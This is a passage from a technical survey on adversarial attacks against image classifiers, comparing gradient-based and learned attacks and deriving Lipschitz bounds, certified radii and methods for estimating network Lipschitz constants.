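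Smaller steps could reduce the jumping, but Doldo and colleagues point out that a signed attack that settles at a local maximum might lower the model's confidence without changing the label. They also tested Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum. It often did no better than fixed steps and sometimes did worse.

### An accurate path can be a weaker attack

An attacker wants a high loss, or at least a wrong label, and doesn't care about an accurate path for its own sake. In the logistic example with a starting score of 1 and λ = 10, the decision boundary is 0.2 away, and the exact trajectory crosses it at about t = 0.24. The following table shows where different methods put the input at t = 0.2.

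The improved Euler method takes a trial step, computes the velocity there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the average of the starting and trial velocities. For dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1, two steps of 0.5 give 2.64 at t = 1, compared with 2.25 for Euler's method and 2.718 for the exact solution.

| Method | Gradients used | Distance from x₀ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
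| Exact path | – | 0.178 | unchanged |
| Euler, two steps of 0.1 | 2 | 0.209 | flipped |
| Euler, four steps of 0.05 | 4 | 0.192 | unchanged |
| Improved Euler, two steps of 0.1 | 4 | 0.175 | unchanged |

The least accurate method is the only one that flips the label, and it uses half as many gradients as the other two. The more accurate methods would also flip it if they ran a little longer, so the example doesn't show that inaccuracy is useful in general.

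The direction of the error is predictable. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, studied gradient descent on a network's weights and found that discrete steps implicitly penalise large gradients. Applied to an attacker climbing J, their analysis says that steps of size τ closely follow the gradient flow of a slightly different objective:

J(x) − (τ/4)‖∇J(x)‖²

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that the error of one step is of order τ² relative to the original flow but τ³ relative to the modified one. The extra term speeds the input up where J curves downwards along the path, which is why the Euler steps in the table run ahead. Where J curves upwards, Euler steps lag behind.

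### The prediction-correction attack

Wan and Huang expect a better solver to give a better attack. They replace Euler's method with the improved Euler method, then restore the sign and the clipping that their differential equation leaves out. Their simplest attack, PC-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at x₀ and take a full FGSM step to a predicted point.
2. Compute the gradient at the predicted point.
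3. Divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm and add the two.
4. Return to x₀ and move every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sum's sign.

Because PC-FGSM restores the sign at the end, it differs from the improved Euler method for the signed flow. Suppose one coordinate of the normalised gradient is 0.3 at x₀ and −0.1 at the predicted point. The improved Euler method would average the velocities +1 and −1 and leave the coordinate unchanged. PC-FGSM adds 0.3 and −0.1, gets a positive number, and moves the coordinate by the full ε. Like FGSM, it normally ends at a corner of the box, and the second gradient only helps to choose the corner. The accuracy theory for the improved Euler method therefore doesn't apply to PC-FGSM.

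The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the percentage success rates of attacks computed on Inception-v3. The iterative attacks took ten steps. Nesterov momentum, used in the last two rows, accumulates past gradients and evaluates each new gradient at a point further ahead.

| Attack | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
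|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.2 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 9.1 |
| PC-FGSM | 94.8 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 9.8 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.9 | 24.7 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| with prediction-correction | 99.9 | 27.6 | 16.8 | 5.2 |
| Nesterov momentum | 99.9 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 13.0 |
| with prediction-correction | 99.9 | 60.7 | 44.2 | 14.1 |

The correction helps the single-step attack most. It adds only two or three percentage points to the transfer rates of plain iterative FGSM on the undefended networks, but more when combined with some other techniques. When Wan and Huang added random resizing and padding to the Nesterov attack, prediction-correction raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 64.5% to 79.6%.

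Each corrected step in these comparisons uses twice as many gradients as an uncorrected one. Wan and Huang also compared attacks with equal numbers of gradients, from 2 to 10, and the corrected attacks still generally did better, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

The comparison between PC-FGSM and iterative FGSM doesn't isolate the solver's accuracy either, because the step size was ε divided by the number of iterations. With ten gradients, PC-FGSM makes one move of size ε, while iterative FGSM makes ten moves of size ε/10. The ten small moves should follow the signed flow more closely, yet PC-FGSM generally had the higher success rate. PC-FGSM usually did best with about three predictions, and its success rate fell when it used more.

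Runge–Kutta methods, which include improved Euler, combine velocities from several trial points to cancel more of the error. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) use them in *Approximating High-Order Adversarial Attacks Using Runge−Kutta Methods* to build an attack that combines the current gradient with gradients from points further ahead. They report better transfer than earlier attacks, but a higher-order solver also averages more gradients, so it is hard to know whether the higher order or the averaging helps.

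### What an independent comparison shows

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks under the same conditions. They computed each attack on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods, and tested it on 1,000 photographs. The last column below gives each attack's average success rate over the twelve targets other than the ResNet-50, five of which had defences.

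Three of the attacks, prediction-correction, IE-FGSM and direction tuning, resemble more careful solvers. IE-FGSM averages the current gradient with the gradient at a point further along that direction. Direction tuning, from *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), takes several small trial steps to bring each large step closer to the steepest direction.

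| Attack | Success on the ResNet-50 (%) | Average on the other targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 28.7 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 21.7 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 33.1 |
| Prediction-correction (PC-I-FGSM) | 99.8 | 33.2 |
| Direction tuning | 100.0 | 36.3 |
| IE-FGSM | 100.0 | 38.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 75.7 |

Ten small steps fool the substitute far more often than one large step, but the resulting examples transfer worse to other models. Small steps follow the substitute's loss more closely, which evidently helps against the substitute but can hurt transfer.

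Prediction-correction performs only as well as ordinary momentum, which needs just one gradient per step. But it beats iterative FGSM by a margin several times larger than in Wan and Huang's own tests, so the two implementations may differ in more than their choice of substitute model.

MEF has about twice the transfer rate of the solver-inspired attacks, although it is not designed to follow a path accurately. It samples points around the current input to find a region where the loss stays high throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flat regions and gradients from several neighbouring points both tend to improve transfer. The second gradient in prediction-correction also comes from a nearby point, so averaging, rather than numerical accuracy, could explain its benefit. But Wang and colleagues also report that optimisers that converge faster tend to transfer better, so the solver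 may also contribute.

The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, so it can't separate these explanations. A better test would use the same step size and number of gradients for every method, then measure how far each method's path is from a reference path computed with very small steps. If accuracy were the cause, success should rise as that distance falls. Neither Wan and Huang's comparisons nor the benchmark measures this distance.

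### Learning the velocity instead

A better solver still follows the input gradient of one particular model. *NODE-AdvGAN* changes the vector field itself, using a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a trained network supplies the velocity:

x′(t) = F(x(t), t), with x(0) = x₀

F is a six-layer convolutional network that takes the current image and the time as input. Five Euler steps of size 0.01 carry the image to t = 0.05, and the program then clips the total change to the budget. This procedure replaces the generator in AdvGAN, an older attack that trains one network to produce perturbations and another to tell the altered images from real ones. Training rewards F for fooling a chosen classifier and for keeping the altered images realistic, and penalises large changes. Once trained, F needs no gradients from the classifier.

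The success rates below are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 15/255. Each attack was tested on the same classifier that the attacker trained against or took gradients from.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 90.5 | 91.8 | 69.1 |
| Nesterov momentum | 90.3 | 97.5 | 72.7 |
| AdvGAN | 97.1 | 86.9 | 74.7 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |

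The learned attack outperforms AdvGAN on all three classifiers, but both iterative gradient attacks outperform it on ResNet-34. Those gradient attacks look unusually weak here. In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to zero at 8/255, whereas here iterative FGSM failed on about 31% of images for DenseNet-121 at nearly twice that budget. Some of the learned attack's lead may therefore come from weak baselines.

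On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it succeeded 97.9% to 99.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% to 91.5% for iterative FGSM. It was also faster than iterative FGSM, taking 1.08 seconds to attack 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 17.10. AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds, not counting the time to train the generators.

Transfer improved most when the attacker trained F with a budget of 10/255 but attacked with 15/255. For attacks trained on VGG16 and tested on DenseNet-121, this raised the success rate from 40.6% to 65.9%, while iterative FGSM with momentum reached 52.0%. The smaller training budget also improved the original AdvGAN, so this gain doesn't depend on the differential equation. The choice of 10/255 relied on transfer results for three of the networks in the final comparison, which probably inflates the method's reported success rates a little.

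Results improved as the number of Euler steps rose to five, with little gain after that, and the method outperformed AdvGAN with three or more steps. Each Euler step applies the six layers again, so adding steps makes the generator deeper as well as the path more accurate, and either change could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, one could train F with five steps and then solve the same equation with fifty. If the attack did not improve, the benefit would come from the network's depth and training.

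More recent attacks use trajectories from generative models. *Dual-Flow* (2025) trains its attack along such a trajectory so that each step adds to the deception, and limits the final change in the ℓ∞ norm. *AdvFM* attacks through a flow-matching model, which generates images by following a learned velocity field, and optimises the attack at both the current point and one further along the trajectory. *AdvFM* argues that looking ahead reduces noise in the gradient, which would help an attack even if the trajectory were inaccurate.

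## How Lipschitz continuity limits the change in output and loss

The damage depends on how far the input moves and how steeply the model responds, regardless of how an attacker computes the path. A Lipschitz constant converts a limit on the distance into a limit on the change in the scores and the loss. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Comparing the change in the scores with the margin shows whether the label can change.

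### From distance to loss

Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and let L be its Lipschitz constant with the ℓ2 norm on both sides. After time T,

‖F(x(T)) − F(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x(T) − x₀‖

The loss depends on the input only through the scores. If it has Lipschitz constant C as a function of the scores, then

|ℓ(x(T)) − ℓ(x₀)| ≤ C·L·‖x(T) − x₀‖

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) use the same product in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* to limit how sensitive the average loss is to an attack.

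For cross-entropy, C = √2. Its derivative with respect to the scores is the softmax probabilities minus a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the true class has probability p, its entry in the derivative has size 1 − p. The other entries are positive and add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The derivative's length is therefore at most √2(1 − p), which never exceeds √2. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar proof. No smaller constant works, because the length approaches √2 as the probability of one wrong class approaches 1. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) covers other norms, and the constant is 1 if we measure the scores in the ℓ1 norm and 2 if we use the ℓ∞ norm.

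For example, if L = 2 and the input moves by 0.5, the scores move by at most 1 and the cross-entropy rises by at most 1.41.

Squared error, ‖F(x) − y‖² for a target y, has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows with the error. With a single score and a target of 0, moving the score from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1, but moving it from 100 to 101 raises the loss by 201. A constant exists only if the scores stay in a bounded range. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) uses the constant 2√K·M for the squared length of K outputs between −M and M, which is squared error with a target of 0. Limiting how far the input moves also bounds the rise in loss. If the error at the start is e and the input moves a distance D, the error at the end is at most e + LD, so the loss rises by at most 2eLD + (LD)².

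### Adding up the loss along the path

The product C·L allows for the steepest slope anywhere, but the input may never go there. By the chain rule,

ℓ(x(T)) − ℓ(x₀) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(x(t))·x′(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(x(t))‖\*·‖x′(t)‖ dt

This path form counts a steep gradient only while the input is moving through the region where the gradient is steep. For gradient flow without a penalty, the velocity equals the gradient, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the loss rises by exactly the integral of ‖∇ℓ‖² over time. The two sides are also equal for the curves of Weigand and colleagues, which always raise the loss as fast as their speed limit allows.

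If we replace the gradient's norm with its maximum G, the path form gives G times the length of the path, which can be much longer than the straight line from x₀ to x(T). On a winding path, G‖x(T) − x₀‖ may therefore be the tighter bound.

With a distance penalty, the radius bound says that the input never gets further than G/λ from x₀. Multiplying by G gives

ℓ(x(t)) − ℓ(x₀) ≤ (G²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) ≤ G²/λ

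A linear loss ℓ(x) = g·x with ‖g‖ = G shows that we can't improve this bound without knowing more about the loss. The input moves in the direction of g, its distance from x₀ is (G/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)), and the loss rises by G times that distance. The increase is 63% of G²/λ at t = 1/λ and 95% at t = 3/λ, and it approaches G²/λ without reaching it. If the attacker sets λ = G/ε to stay within a budget ε, the bound becomes Gε, the same as for a hard budget.

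A related bound covers every attack, including those that do not follow the trajectory. At distance r, the penalised objective J is at most ℓ(x₀) + Gr − (λ/2)r², which is largest at r = G/λ. The robust loss φ of Sinha and colleagues, when its penalty is λ times half the squared distance, is therefore at most ℓ(x₀) + G²/(2λ), even where gradient ascent stops at a poor rest point. The bound can be very loose. In the logistic example with a starting score of 4 and λ = 3, the bound is 4.2, while the true value of φ is 0.18.

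In the same example with a starting score of 1 and λ = 10, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.06, an increase of 0.75. The table compares the bounds on this increase.

| What the bound uses | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|
| The gradient at every point of the path | 0.75 |
| The gradient at x₀, and β | 0.88 |
| The largest gradient on the path, times the final distance | 1.07 |
| G, times the final distance | 1.63 |
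| G²/λ | 2.50 |

The path form is exact here because the gradient and the velocity point in the same direction, but it requires the whole trajectory. The bound of 0.88 can be calculated without the whole trajectory, as g₀D + ½βD², where g₀ is the length of the gradient at x₀ and D = g₀/(λ − β) = 0.36 is the bound on the displacement.

### The certified radius

None of these bounds says whether the label changes. For that we need the difference between two scores. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. Their score difference is the dot product of F(x) with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so when the input moves a distance ‖r‖, the difference changes by at most √2·L‖r‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

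‖r‖ < margin/(√2·L)

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably stays the same. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this version. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses Lipschitz certificates for networks with one to two billion parameters.

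Suppose a network with L = 2 gives a photograph the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The margin is 2, so the certified radius is 2/(2√2), about 0.71. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, the margin can fall by at most 1.41, which leaves at least 0.59.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) gives the formula for a general ℓp norm, replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2. L must also be the constant for the chosen norm, which may be much larger than the constant for ℓ2.

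A large margin is little evidence of robustness without a known Lipschitz constant L. On one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 on the same photograph, but this gave it a certified radius of about 0.24. The ResNet-56's L must be at least about 100 for its margin to disappear over such a short distance.

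The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes can give a tighter bound. If the last layer is linear, with a row of weights w_j for each class j, Tsuzuku and colleagues replace √2·L by ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. Two classes with similar rows then get a much smaller constant, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

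### Local constants for score differences

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) introduced guarantees for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They object to global Lipschitz constants because a good classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions determine the global constant, although most inputs are far from them.

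They therefore bound the slope only within a distance R of the input, and only for score differences. Let c be the predicted class and define

K_j(R) = the largest ‖∇F_c(z) − ∇F_j(z)‖\* over all z with ‖z − x₀‖ ≤ R

The predicted class then cannot change within the distance

max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (F_c(x₀) − F_j(x₀))/K_j(R) }

The bound holds because the score difference falls by at most K_j(R) per unit of distance along the straight line from x₀ to the altered input, as long as the line stays within distance R of x₀. The outer minimum with R is necessary because K_j(R) does not bound the slope beyond that distance. A larger R covers a larger region but usually includes steeper slopes, which increase K_j(R), so the best R balances the two effects.

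For example, suppose the input is a single number, x₀ = 0, and the difference between the two scores is 2 − x². Within R of 0, the slope is at most 2R, so the certified distance is the smaller of R and 2/(2R). It is largest at R = 1, where it equals 1. The label changes at a distance of √2, about 1.41. A global Lipschitz constant would certify nothing, because the slope grows without limit.

For a linear classifier, the score has the same slope everywhere, so the certified distance equals the true distance to the decision boundary. In the logistic example, the starting score is 1 and the slope is 5, so both distances are 1/5 = 0.2.

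Hein and Andriushchenko computed guarantees from both global and local Lipschitz constants for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The global guarantee was weaker under every training method, averaging between 21% and 69% of the local one on MNIST and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10.

They also trained classifiers with a penalty on the squared differences between the scores' input gradients at the training points. On MNIST this generally made the networks more robust, with a similar or lower error rate, but on CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. The computation their method needs to bound the local slope grows quickly as layers are added, and they left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem.

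Later methods work on deeper networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a local Lipschitz constant that is valid within a chosen distance of the input and uses it as L in the certified radius, margin/(√2·L). In one test, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from a simple global Lipschitz bound of 236.

### Bounds from the gradient of the loss

A network has many scores but only one loss, so some researchers apply the same reasoning to the loss. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) adds an average version of the bound Gε. An attack of size ε raises the average loss over the data by at most Rε plus terms of order ε², where R is the average norm of the input gradient. This bound follows from the linear approximation behind FGSM. R can be much smaller than G, which makes the bound useful,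 but the ε² terms may matter for larger attacks.

Finlay and colleagues penalised the largest gradient in each training batch and combined this with adversarial training and an extra layer that limits the size of the scores. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss gradient they observed on the test images fell from 85 to 9, and the median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.09 to 0.56. An attack of size 0.1 caused errors on 12% of the images, down from 54%. We wouldn't expect the roughly sixfold increase in median distance to match the roughly ninefold drop in the largest gradient exactly, since the median distance also depends on the gradient at a typical image.

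*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* makes use of that local gradient. Its global bound is Δ/G, where Δ = ℓ₀ − ℓ(x₀) is the gap between the clean input's loss and the threshold ℓ₀ for an error. For the local version, define

ω(ε) = the most by which ℓ(x + r) can exceed ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·r, over all x and all ‖r‖ ≤ ε

No change of size ε can cause an error if

g₀ε + ω(ε) < Δ

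where g₀ is now the dual norm of the gradient at x₀. With a smooth loss, ω(ε) is at most ½βε², and solving for ε gives a certified distance of

(√(g₀² + 2βΔ) − g₀)/β

The local bound is tighter than the global bound exactly when Δ < 2G(G − g₀)/β. It therefore works best when the gradient at the input is well below its maximum, the gap is small and the curvature is low.

In the logistic example with a starting score of 1, the loss can rise by Δ = 0.38 before it reaches the threshold of ln 2. The global bound certifies a radius of 0.076 and the local bound certifies 0.195. The decision boundary is 0.2 away. If β were 100 instead of 6.25, the local bound would certify only 0.075, slightly less than the global one.

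For the penalised problem, the same expansion gives an upper bound of g₀²/(2(λ − β)) on the gain in J when λ > β. In the logistic example with λ = 10, the bound is 0.24 and the actual gain is 0.21. The paper uses this result to justify training with a penalty on the squared input gradient.

The experiments use a different loss, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. This loss is negative exactly when the model is right, so ℓ₀ = 0. The table gives average ℓ2 distances. On ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the top five.

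| Network | Global bound | Local bound | Closest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty | 0.26 | 1.23 | 1.75 |

The local bound is usually much closer to the attacks' measured effect. It fails on the undefended CIFAR-10 network because the loss is far from linear. At a distance of 0.5, the estimated ω is 1.80, but the gap cannot exceed 1. The gradient penalty reduces ω to 0.02, although the network then misclassifies 20% of unaltered images instead of 4%.

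The paper estimates G and ω by sampling, so these figures are not certificates. In its ℓ∞ tests with a budget of 8/255, the local bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% for one network trained with a gradient penalty, but attacks reached 58.7%, so the estimated bound was not valid.

### Loss, errors and the scale of the scores

A limit on the loss is a weaker guarantee than a limit on errors. With cross-entropy, only a loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct label. In the example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the loss starts at 0.17 and can grow by at most 2√2 per unit of distance, so it certifies a radius of only 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the margin. The margin itself, or a loss whose sign shows whether the model is right, is better for proving that a label is stable.

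Even then, the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model can still have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and certifies at a given distance.

Another objection is that L depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. Dividing every score by 10 divides L by 10 but leaves every prediction, and so every adversarial example, unchanged. In the example, L falls from 2 to 0.2, and the most that an attack moving the input by 0.5 can raise the cross-entropy falls from 1.41 to 0.14, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

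L should be compared with the margin, which also falls by a factor of 10, from 2 to 0.2, so the certified radius is still 0.71. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's scores by a constant to make its confidence match its accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same cancellation for this method, which therefore can't make the network more robust.

Certificates based on cross-entropy lack this protection. After the division, the loss on the clean photograph is 0.94, already above ln 2, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Multiplying the scores by 10 instead makes the starting loss almost zero but raises L to 20, and the radius falls to 0.02. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* uses the same argument to explain why some defences that shrink the gradient give no real protection. The bound G²/λ has the same weakness, because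 shrinking the scores also shrinks G. The penalised trajectory then stops earlier, but the attacker can lower λ to compensate.

Limiting L during training is different from rescaling afterwards, because the network has to find other ways to separate the classes. Chiron and colleagues trained networks with various values of L and found that confidence matched accuracy best at L ≈ 32. For a network trained with L = 1, multiplying the scores by only about 1.85 gave the best match. They attribute most of the difference to the lower accuracy of the tightly constrained network. Krishnan and colleagues prove that reaching a given average loss requires L to be above a minimum that depends on the loss function and the data.

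### What a large constant leaves open

As Szegedy and colleagues stressed, a large L does not mean that adversarial examples exist. The steep region may be far from the input, or the slope may point in a direction that doesn't affect the label. For example, adding the same steep function to every score can make L arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this problem by using differences between scores, where the added function cancels.

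The calculated L can also be far above the true one. Tsuzuku and colleagues compare four distances, each at most as large as the next:

margin/(calculated L) ≤ margin/(true global L) ≤ margin/(local L) ≤ smallest adversarial change

Here they leave out the constant factor. For a network with ordinary training, they estimated the three successive ratios as 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Multiplied together, these make the smallest attack found about 80 times as large as the certified distance, and almost all of the gap comes from the calculated L. The split is approximate because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find.

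The true accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under any attack that someone has tried. If these two bounds are close, we know the true value well. If they are far apart, either the certificate is loose or the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from L alone. Proving that a nearby adversarial example exists takes a different kind of argument from a Lipschitz bound.

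Underestimating L is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the certified radius too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) stresses that a sound certificate needs an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. Even when the formula is correct, the program that implements it can be flawed. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, this certifier issued certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

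### Distance and what people notice

All these guarantees depend on a norm, which may not match what a person sees. Moving a picture of fine stripes sideways by one pixel can change nearly every pixel value, so the ℓ2 distance is large although the picture looks the same. Conversely, Tsuzuku and colleagues show pairs of images that look clearly different but provably get the same label from their network.

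A larger certified radius is not always better, because it can guarantee the original label for images that should have a different one. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for a small change to a handwritten 1 that would alter the label a network gave it. For a network trained with dropout, a change of ℓ2 length 1.1 was enough, and the digit was still plainly a 1. For a network trained with their own penalty, the length had to be 2.6, and the result looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so they considered the new label correct.

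Changing the norm also changes the strength of the guarantee. On a 32-by-32 colour photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.71 covers every attack that changes each colour value by up to about 3.2/255. It does not cover every attack within the common limit of 8/255, because those can reach an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

The derivation works for any distance for which we can bound L. Brau and colleagues cite a certificate for text classifiers that measures distance by the number of edits to the text. We should choose the distance based on the changes an attacker could make without altering the right answer, and no ℓp norm captures all of those changes for photographs.

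## Estimating and enforcing the Lipschitz constant of a network

A certified radius has L in its denominator, so its usefulness depends on the value of L we use. Every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. We can estimate the constant after training, or build the network so that we know it in advance.

### The product of layer norms

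A linear layer Wx + b stretches distances by at most the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W. ReLU and most other activation functions never increase a distance. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, therefore,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖

The weights alone are enough to compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that holds for every input. This takes little compute because it requires only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix W. The power method is usually used to find that value. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most.

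The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a two-layer network is f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and ½, and W₂ multiplies them by ½ and 2. The scalings cancel, so f(x) = ReLU(x) and L = 1. But each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. Five copies in a row, with a ReLU between them, still have L = 1, but the product is 1,024.

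The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised network in which every layer stretches one random direction much more than the rest. They found that the product is too high by a factor of at least about π per activation layer, or about 100 for five linear layers with four activation layers between them. Their method, SeqLip, splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and bounds each pair together.

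They compared the two bounds on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input space approximates the true constant well.

| Linear layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product is more than 1,100 times too high. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the product was 36 million, while SeqLip gave 5.5 million. The SeqLip figure is not a guaranteed upper bound, because on large layers the method uses a greedy search and keeps only the 200 largest singular values.

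### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU has slope 0 or 1. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope at any input is therefore W₂·diag(σ)·W₁, where σ lists which units are on (1) or off (0). The Lipschitz constant L is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns σ that some input produces. There are about a million possible patterns with twenty hidden units, and about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

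Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them. They choose the weights so that the squared norm becomes a convex quadratic function of σ, and maximising such a function over a cube is known to be NP-hard. This doesn't rule out exact answers for small networks, or good upper bounds for large ones.

### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter bound has to consider all the layers together. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a method called LipSDP. Take two inputs x and y and a network with one hidden layer. Let pᵢ be the difference between the two values that enter unit i, and qᵢ the difference between the two values that leave it. Since the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and so

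qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0

LipSDP then finds the smallest ρ for which some weights tᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

ρ‖x − y‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ 2·Σ tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

for every possible x − y and q. The right side is never negative for the real network, so √ρ is a valid upper bound on L. Both sides are quadratic, and the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

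One version uses one weight per neuron, and a faster version uses one weight per layer. In the two-layer example above, the first gives a bound of exactly 1 and the second gives 2.125, compared with 4 for the product of norms.

LipSDP's bound can still be too high, because its constraints allow combinations of slopes that no input produces. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so L = 1. Its two units are never active at the same time, but the constraints allow them to be, so LipSDP returns 2.

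Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖W_K⋯W₁‖, as a lower bound on L. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP's bounds came close to this norm, and they conclude that they had nearly found the true constant. But ‖W_K⋯W₁‖ is the constant the network would have if every unit were always on, and in the example above it is 2, which is larger than the true L. Their result shows that LipSDP came close to the best value its constraints allow, but the true constants could be lower.

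Computation time is the main drawback. On a nine-core computer, the per-neuron version took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a 500-layer network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, but each split reintroduces the looseness of the product bound.

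They also proposed a third version, which adds constraints between pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate, but it is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample, a small network that approximates a cosine and so has L ≈ 1, for which this version returns arbitrarily small "upper bounds". The other two versions are unaffected.

Later methods need less computation. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE works layer by layer and gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while EP-LipSDP recasts the problem in terms of eigenvalues without loosening the bound. The local bounds from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* approach the exact slope as the region around the input shrinks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) checks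 the matrix condition on random subspaces during training and reports lowering the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. But according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP generally remain much less scalable than the product of norms.

### Sampled constants

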